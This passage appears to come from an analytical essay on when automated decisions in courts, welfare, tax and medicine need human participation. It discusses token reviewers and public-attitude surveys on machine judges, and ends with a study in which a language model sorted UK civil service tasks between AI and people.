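Some reasons for including a person don't depend on how well that person reviews. A patient can still sue a doctor who signs every refusal unread, and an employer can still dismiss that doctor. Requiring a signature also slows the process down and keeps the doctor employed. But if the employer punished disagreement, the doctor may be just a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for decisions they had little power to change. Accountability also doesn't require a person to sign each decision. In 2024 Australia's public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct over Robodebt, though the scheme's software had raised most of the debts.

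Tasioulas thinks people are owed the reasons that led to a decision. If the software settled the case, a reviewer can still write reasons, but they are not the ones that led to the decision.

Error correction is lost, because it requires a reviewer who sometimes disagrees with the software and is usually right when they do. Interpretation is lost too. If software refuses Maria's hardship claim and an officer confirms the refusal after two minutes, the software's interpretation of "exceptional" has decided the claim. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the refusal might well count as an automated decision in European law, despite the officer's signature.

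A council that wants its officers to interpret claims therefore has to give them more than a button for approving the system's output. The child protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial had information that the algorithm lacked, colleagues to discuss it with, and freedom to ignore the score. Staff at naviHealth, if STAT's account is right, were expected to stay within 1% of the algorithm's prediction.

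## Do people accept decisions made by machines?

People may be more willing to accept a machine's decisions if a human reviews them, even if the reviewer never corrects any. Acceptance matters to any court or agency, since people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. It matters even more to conventionalists, who think a decision's legal force depends on acceptance.

### Perceived legitimacy and legitimacy itself

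*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, in which power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. This belief is called perceived legitimacy, and a good survey can measure it.

Whether people accept a power is a separate question from whether it is rightful. In 1900 most people would probably have objected to being sentenced by a woman, but that was no reason to think her sentence couldn't bind them. People can also accept decisions they ought to reject, for instance because nobody has told them how the program works.

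In *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, Flórez Rojas (2025) argues that legal legitimacy depends on both normative correctness and social acceptance. If so, surveys can supply part of the evidence for legitimacy by measuring acceptance. But they can't show that acceptance matters, or how much, because that is a moral question and a survey about it would only collect more opinions.

The five views about which decisions need a human are also claims about what is right, so no survey can refute them directly. But they suggest different explanations of why people object to machines, which lead to different predictions. If people care only about quality, they should stop objecting once they believe the machine decides better. If they think machines can't interpret vague rules, they should object more to a machine sentencing an offender than to one inspecting a damaged camera. If they want someone to answer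 for the decision, they should be satisfied with a reviewer who has real control but not with one who merely signs.

If people object on principle, for example because a machine can never swap places with a defendant, their objection should persist however good the machine is. If the objection is a convention, it should vary between countries and weaken as people get used to machines, as Coglianese expects.

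### Human and machine judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested 1,710 Americans' attitudes to machine judges in September 2020. Each participant read one of three stories about a man named John Smith. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says has a smudge on the lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he is waiting to be sentenced for manslaughter after he robbed a bank and waved a gun at a teller, who died of a heart attack.

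John lost in every version of the scenario. The researchers made the decision-maker a human in some versions and an algorithm in others, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted in the decision.

Participants rated the algorithm's procedure as less fair by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised the fairness rating by about 0.3 points in both experiments.

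These improvements helped humans and algorithms by similar amounts, so the gap between them remained when both followed the same procedure. But an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an understandable decision caught up with a human who offered neither. In the second experiment, the two improvements added up to 0.58 points, the same as the gap. This comparison matters in practice because many officials decide cases without a hearing and explain little.

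The participants thought a hearing before an algorithm was worth something, so they seem to disagree with The Nation (2026), which objects that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of being heard. They seemed to value it a little less than a hearing before a human, but in both experiments that difference could have been chance. They had only read about a hearing, though, and someone who had to plead for bail before a computer might feel differently.

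The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. We would expect this order if people objected to machines that interpret vague standards or punish, but the differences between the cases were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is consistent across the three cases. This conclusion may be too strong, because only about 550 people read each story and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

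The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in the bail experiment and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a voice for only 2%. Although the researchers had described the algorithm as very accurate, many participants apparently didn't believe it was as accurate as a human. Much of what looks like a principled objection to machine judges may therefore be doubt about how well they work. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test, and the remaining 30% or so of the gap could include objections of principle.

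A later article by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach (2026), listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, supports the finding about explanations. It describes how giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer and helps narrow the gap between human and AI decisions.

### The effect of a token reviewer

In most real systems a person has at least a formal role. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a human who consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. Its two experiments covered sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants in total. Adding the human eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation.

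The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), a seminar abstract for an earlier version of the work, adds that Black participants saw a smaller gap between human and machine courts to begin with. This may be because people who expect human judges to treat them unfairly find a human judge less reassuring.

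These results are a good reason not to treat acceptance as proof of legitimacy. A judge who glances at a recommendation is unlikely to catch a mistake in it, yet participants were about as satisfied with this arrangement as with a human deciding alone. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. UnitedHealth's critics could make the same complaint about doctors who sign refusals when a program has in effect already made the decision.

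The results also count against the idea that people object to machines because they want someone with real control to answer for each decision. People seem to care whether a human formally has the last word, which looks more like attachment to a convention. More charitably, participants may have assumed that a judge who spent little time on the recommendation had seen nothing wrong with it.

### Objections to automating occupations

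In a 2025 study of American attitudes to work, Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate doubts about AI's performance from objections of principle. They surveyed 2,357 adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first considering AI as it was, then imagining AI that did the job better than people and cost less.

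The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the better version. People were willing to automate the work of clerks, transportation planners and data entry workers, among others. Nobody gained experience of AI between the two ratings, so growing used to it can't explain the rise of 28 percentage points. The rise is strong evidence that many people object to machines because they expect them to do the job badly.

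The other 42% of occupations are a mixture. According to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), respondents felt strong moral repugnance towards automating about 12% of all occupations, including funeral directors, athletes, artists, clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley measured repugnance with a scale for the belief that using AI in an occupation is wrong whatever the benefits.

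That leaves about 30% of occupations that people didn't want to automate even with better AI, but didn't find strongly repugnant to automate. Examples from the 42% include nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers. There is no obvious moral principle against machine-made bread, but people may worry about bakers' jobs or enjoy buying bread from someone they know. They may also doubt that a reactor would be safe without an operator. So people can oppose automation described as better and cheaper without objecting on principle.

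The study is also an imperfect guide to decisions, because it looks at occupations, and each occupation includes many tasks. Most of the jobs that people find it repugnant to automate involve care, performance or religion, and few involve deciding what someone is legally owed. One exception is fraud examiner, which the institute lists among the jobs where people morally object to AI even when it is capable. Michigan's MIDAS system automated part of that job, with terrible results.

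Other research suggests that people dislike some machine decisions for reasons besides danger. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people rated AI that makes hiring decisions without human review as less acceptable than AI that drives a car with no human on board, although the car is more likely to kill someone. But people don't always prefer a human. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to make decisions about redistribution, but they rated the decisions that humans made more favourably. A council could therefore get different answers if it asked residents which they preferred and if it asked how fair their last decision was.

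### Change over time and differences between countries

To test whether attitudes are conventional, researchers would need to ask the same question repeatedly as people gain experience with machine decisions, which they have rarely done. The closest evidence is that the gap between human and machine judges appeared in 2020 and 2021 and again in the experiments published in 2026. Because the experiments differed in design, we can't tell whether the gap has shrunk.

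The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that the share of people who said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% between two British surveys. This suggests that familiarity has not made people less interested in safeguards, but someone can want regulation and still accept a machine's decision. Many people have also had little chance to get used to machine decisions, at least knowingly. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* reports that only 18% of UK adults had heard of AI being used in welfare assessments, compared with 93% for driverless cars.

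Trust in US state courts has barely changed, at 61% in 2023, 63% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, according to Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*. Over half of those polled in 2025 feared AI would do the courts more harm than good, according to Hoodline's *State Courts Earn Top Marks in Trust Among Government Institutions* (2026). These polls concern courts with human judges, but they would be a useful baseline if any state automated some of its rulings.

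Young people may be more willing than older people to accept machine judges. Boston University's *Survey* (2022) found that Americans aged 18 to 34 were over 30 percentage points more receptive than those aged 55 or older to AI replacing people in a group of jobs that included trial judge. If they keep their views as they age, opposition will weaken. But they might become more cautious once they have more to lose in court, and a single survey can't show which will happen.

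Comparisons between countries are more informative. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* describes a survey of over 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations. Heise's *Significant differences in the fear of AI in professions* reports that average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. The researchers attribute the low levels to experience with technology, media portrayals and AI policy, which is roughly what a conventionalist would expect.

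However, people in almost every country feared AI judges the most. This could support the view that judging by its nature needs a human, but it may also reflect a shared convention, since almost everyone in the study grew up with human judges.

### Telling a principle from a convention

A single survey can't easily distinguish a deeply held convention from a principle. Many people would be shocked to see a mourner in bright red at a funeral, even if they were told that red was cheaper and more comfortable. Yet mourning colours differ between countries. Similarly, the repugnance that Friis and Riley measured may be a response to something essential about caring for children, or it may reflect what Americans are used to. Riley notes that views could change once automation stops being hypothetical, and thinks people might become less comfortable with it.

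The existing studies are better at separating doubts about performance from other objections, but even on this the evidence is weaker for judges than for clerks. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia described the human and the algorithm as equally competent, so they didn't test whether people would accept a clearly better algorithm.

Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, planned a survey experiment for May 2026 with about 1,500 Americans, on either AI judges or autonomous weapons. They would offer participants improvements over the human system in performance, equal treatment and cost, rising from 1% to 100%. Anyone who rejected the AI at every level on all three would count as a "never-switcher". Some participants would consider a fully autonomous system, and others one in which a human authorises or can override each decision.

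The researchers also planned to test how much people's objections were worth to them. Participants would be able to change a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, but only by giving up part of a small bonus. The registry entry contains the design but no results.

If many participants rejected AI judges however large the promised improvement in performance, but would accept judges with AI advice if the improvement were large enough, that would be the best evidence so far that the public objects to machine judges for reasons other than performance. Some of these participants might still not believe the promised improvements. To find out whether the rest objected on principle or out of convention, researchers would have to question the same people again after they had lived with machine judges for several years.

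## Which tasks need human participation on each view

A council that is choosing software this year can't wait for those surveys, or for philosophers to agree. But it can work out what each of the five views would require by asking four questions about a decision:

1. Does it call for interpretation, must someone be liable or answerable for it, and does its legitimacy matter because it binds people?
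2. Is each of those features intrinsic, practice-dependent or conventional?
3. Which kind of participation would serve the feature: approving each decision, a veto, later review, or limits set in advance?
4. Can a person in that role do what the role requires?

A rule can need interpreting without needing an officer to interpret it, so the council has to ask separately how fixed the need for a person is. One test is whether any legal system has changed who decides while the practice carried on. In Britain, the law on significant automated decisions moved on 5 February 2026 from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Refusing a loan still counts as a refusal under the new rules, which suggests that the need for a person there was conventional. But the absence of such a change doesn't show that a task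 needs a person. If every country has human judges, that may be because sentencing requires them or because nobody has tried anything else.

The features also differ in the human participation they require. Compensation requires none, while answerability requires someone to have control, which can mean setting limits and watching the results. Interpretation has to happen before the outcome is fixed, either in the individual case or in advance, as when councillors choose one reading for all claims. A hearing is worth little unless the person holding it is free to change the result.

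Many arrangements for human review seem adequate as described but give the reviewer a job that a person can't do. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, British employers must ensure that a human can influence a decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A reviewer also needs enough time and some way of noticing what the software missed. If nobody could do the job as designed, the council should redesign it, or admit that the software is deciding and look for another safeguard.

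### The four cases

The simple tax assessment binds the employee, so its legitimacy matters. The need for an official is a matter of convention, as Germany's automated assessments show. Having a clerk approve the sum would not answer the deeper question of whether the state may rightfully tax wages at all. Limits set in advance, with an official available if the employee objects, suit this case because legislators have already made nearly every choice. An official can check one disputed bill well by comparing it with a payslip, but would probably miss a wrong sum if they had to approve thousands of correct ones a day.

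The acne prescription mainly raises a question of liability, and Utah's pilot suggests that having a doctor approve each prescription is a matter of convention. A physician can set limits and review the results, though later review mainly protects future patients.

Deciding the hardship claim is mostly a matter of interpretation, and the rule as written can't be applied without it, but nobody has shown that the interpretation inherently requires a person. If the council wants an officer's interpretation, it will get it only by requiring the officer's approval and ensuring that the officer reads the claim, can telephone the claimant, and is free to disagree with the software. A veto with a short deadline would in practice leave most of the interpreting to the software.

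A prison sentence has all the features except personal liability for damages. The best argument for requiring a judge is the practice-dependent one that punishment expresses condemnation. Approval is the only kind of participation that serves this purpose, and the judge has to approve the reasons as well as the number of years. Judges can do this if they have the evidence and the time, but perhaps not if they see only a recommended term and a summary.

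The table shows who each view would require to take part. It also explains why people who share a view could reasonably disagree about some cases.

| View | Simple tax assessment | Acne prescription | Hardship claim | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation needs a person | An official, for unusual returns only | Nobody, if the protocol fits the patient | An officer, for every claim | A judge |
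| Someone must answer for the decision | *Disputed.* An official who controls the software seems enough, but the "non-delegable core" of Engin and colleagues includes coercive power and might require approval of every bill. | A physician or executive who controls the software | *Disputed.* An officer must decide if nobody may delegate moral judgement in context; otherwise a manager who controls the software could answer for it. | *Disputed.* A judge can answer to the defendant directly, but a minister who controlled the software might also deserve the blame. |
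| Only a person can make it binding | An official, on appeal | Nobody, because it doesn't bind the patient | *Disputed.* The stakes support a right to ask for an officer, but a refusal condemns nobody and so may bind without one. | A judge, who must adopt the sentence and the reasons |
| The law assigns the role | Whoever the law names; in Germany, often nobody | Whoever the state requires; in Utah, a physician | Whoever the scheme names | A judge, until the law changes |
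| Only quality matters | Someone to check a sample, if this reduces errors | A physician, until tests show that approval adds too little | *Disputed.* Software may be more consistent, but people don't agree on which claims are exceptional. | *Disputed.* Software may vary less than judges, but people don't agree on what a sentence should achieve. |

The conventionalist row looks the least demanding because it describes the law as it is. A conventionalist advising Parliament on a new rule would need reasons from the other rows.

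The answerability row has the most disputes, and nearly all of them depend on whether the person who answers for a decision must also make it.

### Agreement for different reasons

All five views can support keeping a judge for prison sentences today, but their reasons imply different work for the judge. Suppose software drafts a sentence and the judge has ten minutes to spend on it. If the judge is there to interpret the law, the judge should spend the time on whatever the law leaves open, such as whether a defendant's years of caring for a sick parent count in their favour. If the judge is there to make the sentence binding, the time would be better spent hearing the defendant and then deciding whether to adopt the draft.

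Someone who wants an answerable judge would want the judge to check enough that it is fair to blame them for a mistake. If only quality matters, the judge should check the facts that the software most often gets wrong, and leave the draft alone if judges' changes tend to make sentences worse. A conventionalist could accept whatever the rules of procedure require, even if only a signature.

All sides could therefore support a law requiring a judge to approve every sentence, but the law could still disappoint most of them, because the judge might sign in one minute without interpreting anything or listening to anyone.

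People who hold different views can also agree, for different reasons, that a task needs no human. On nearly every reading of the five views, no official needs to approve an ordinary tax bill, but a tax office that just removed its staff would satisfy few of them. The office would still need a way to detect returns that the rules weren't written for, someone accountable for the software, and an official to hear appeals. A person who samples the bills for errors could help with the first two but not with appeals.

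While prescribing software is new, having a physician approve each prescription serves both quality and answerability. Once the software's error rate is known to be very low, someone who cares only about quality would drop the approval and perhaps, eventually, the physician, but someone who wants answerability would keep a person in control even if that person never caught a mistake.

### Decisions made in steps

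The examples so far have treated each decision as a single act, but offices usually decide in steps. In Maria's hardship claim, software might first check the form, summarise her letter and compare her income with that of other households. An officer then decides whether her hardship is exceptional and chooses a percentage. Suppose the letter mentions the £60 a week she spends travelling to look after her father, but the summary omits it because travel is not on the list of household costs. The officer reads in the summary about a broken boiler, considers the claim carefully and refuses it. The officer did not defer to the software, but much of the interpretation lay in deciding whether the cost of caring for a parent was relevant, and the software had already treated it as irrelevant.

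Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, discuss this problem in European data protection law. They point out that automated steps early in a process can rule out an outcome that the person at the end might have chosen. A process can also have adequate human input overall while some of the people it affects get none. They doubt that courts and regulators can find clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic cases, partly because it is often unclear which step counts as "the decision". The SCHUFA ruling has since settled that question for credit scores on which a lender draws strongly, but a summary has no score that a court could compare with the outcome.

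In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools for the British government, describes a similar difficulty with public consultations. Officials may receive thousands of responses to a proposed law, and software can label each one by theme. Benjosaur argues that choosing a response's main theme is a value judgement that loses information, and that the themes then limit which policies seem reasonable. Ministers still make the final choice, but from a narrower range. By contrast, software that only forwards a report to the right inbox lets its readers see everything in it.

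However, human assistants also summarise, and two of them may describe the same response differently. benjosaur therefore accepts that a different outcome does not prove that people have lost control. If ministers can legitimately rely on a junior official's summary, those who care about quality or answerability have no general objection to a machine's. They should object if the machine's summaries are worse, or if nobody has checked what the summaries leave out. Someone who thinks that interpretation needs a person has a more basic objection, because deciding what is relevant is part of interpreting.

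The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a draft from Britain's data protection regulator, distinguishes early steps by their effects. Under the draft, a hospital that uses software to sort incoming patients by urgency is making automated decisions unless a person is meaningfully involved. Using AI to summarise a meeting usually does not count, because it rarely has a significant effect on anyone. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the summary is for. A summary of Maria's letter is more like sorting patients than summarising a meeting. The draft also warns that organisations which misidentify the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point.

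Screening is the clearest case where a person may be needed before the final signature. Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, imagines someone in New Zealand who rings a law firm 80 days after being dismissed. Employees there have 90 days to raise most grievances. The firm's software decides that the caller does not meet its criteria, no lawyer sees the enquiry, and the deadline passes ten days later. Likewise, a manager who signs a shortlist of job applicants does not see the applicants who were screened out.

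According to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations on the Use of Automated Decision-Making*, the ICO engaged with over 30 employers about recruitment and reported in March 2026 that they often relied solely on automated tools, without effective human oversight.

Strydom suggests that an enquiry should go to a person if it mentions dismissal or a deadline or shows signs of distress, regardless of the software's assessment. In one passage every declined enquiry should go to a person too, but in another it is enough to audit a sample weighted towards rejections. These two proposals differ greatly in how many wrongly rejected people they would help. Suppose software screens 1,000 hardship claims, passes 300 to officers and rejects 700, of which 35 are rejected wrongly. However carefully the officers read the 300 claims, they will find none of the 35. If someone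 also rereads a random 70 of the rejections, there is about a 98% chance that the sample contains at least one mistake. The council would then probably learn that its software has a fault, but on average the sample would include only three or four of the 35 claimants, and the others would still get no help.

Someone who cares only about quality might accept the sample, since the council can use it to fix the software for everyone. The sample would not satisfy someone who thinks interpretation needs a person, because the software would have interpreted 630 of the claims by itself.

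The council should therefore ask the four questions about each step, and whether anyone later in the process can see what it removed. An officer can redo a sum from the figures on the form. A summary is safer if the officer also has the original letter and time to read it. If software rejects a claim, nobody sees it again unless the council arranges for someone to look.

### Sorting the tasks of the UK civil service

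In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) extracted about 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 civil service job adverts and had eight language models estimate how much of each task current AI could perform. These scores measure technical ability, not whether a machine may do the work. In the first version of the study, posted in December 2025, a single model gave the processing of visit visa applications 0.8 out of 1, although a visa decision determines whether someone may enter the country.

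Another exercise examined which tasks had to stay with people. Each team had to lose one post, and Claude Opus 5.5 chose which one. The model set aside for people any task in that role that needed physical presence, "a specific person's accountability or legal authority", trust built through a relationship, or judgement on a contested value. It then applied the same test to the rest of the team's work, removed the tasks AI could do, regrouped the remaining ones into new roles, and proposed human work to fill the spare time.

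Across the 80 teams, the lost posts accounted for 5.1% of working hours and the model classified another 9.2% as automatable, leaving 85.7% with people. This last figure does not measure how much work needs a particular person's authority, because outside the role that lost a post, the model had to give reasons only for the tasks it removed. A task could have stayed because the law required a named official, because someone had to be in the room, or because the model's instructions encouraged caution.

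The human work that the model added shows its reasons more clearly. Of 541 additions, 12% were there because someone had to take legal or formal responsibility, and 39% involved checking AI output or handling cases the AI could not. In one human resources team, AI took over a regular report that had taken an employee about 11 hours a week. The employee took on three hours of checking AI-generated reports and two of signing off the release of sensitive data, such as pay figures.

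Ledingham and colleagues ran the exercise once for each team and did not check the results with managers or human resources staff. The choice of model can also greatly affect the results. When the researchers had models redesign individual jobs in a pilot with 100 adverts, the new tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed scored 0.161 lower for automation potential than the tasks they replaced, but with another model the difference was only 0.012.

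The main weakness is that the instructions rely on a job advert to show whether a task needs accountability, and a better model would not fix this. Adverts rarely give the reason a named person must sign, which could be a statute, an office habit or the nature of the decision. The model can therefore identify tasks that seem to need someone's authority, but not whether that need is conventional. It might classify a task as needing a human because of a signature requirement that Parliament could abolish next year.

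The model also judged tasks one by one, which makes it easy to overlook an early step that determines a later one. The human resources report, for example, helps determine which problems senior managers discuss. An employee who checks it may notice that a reported rise in resignations comes from faulty data, but is less likely to notice a real rise that the software left out.
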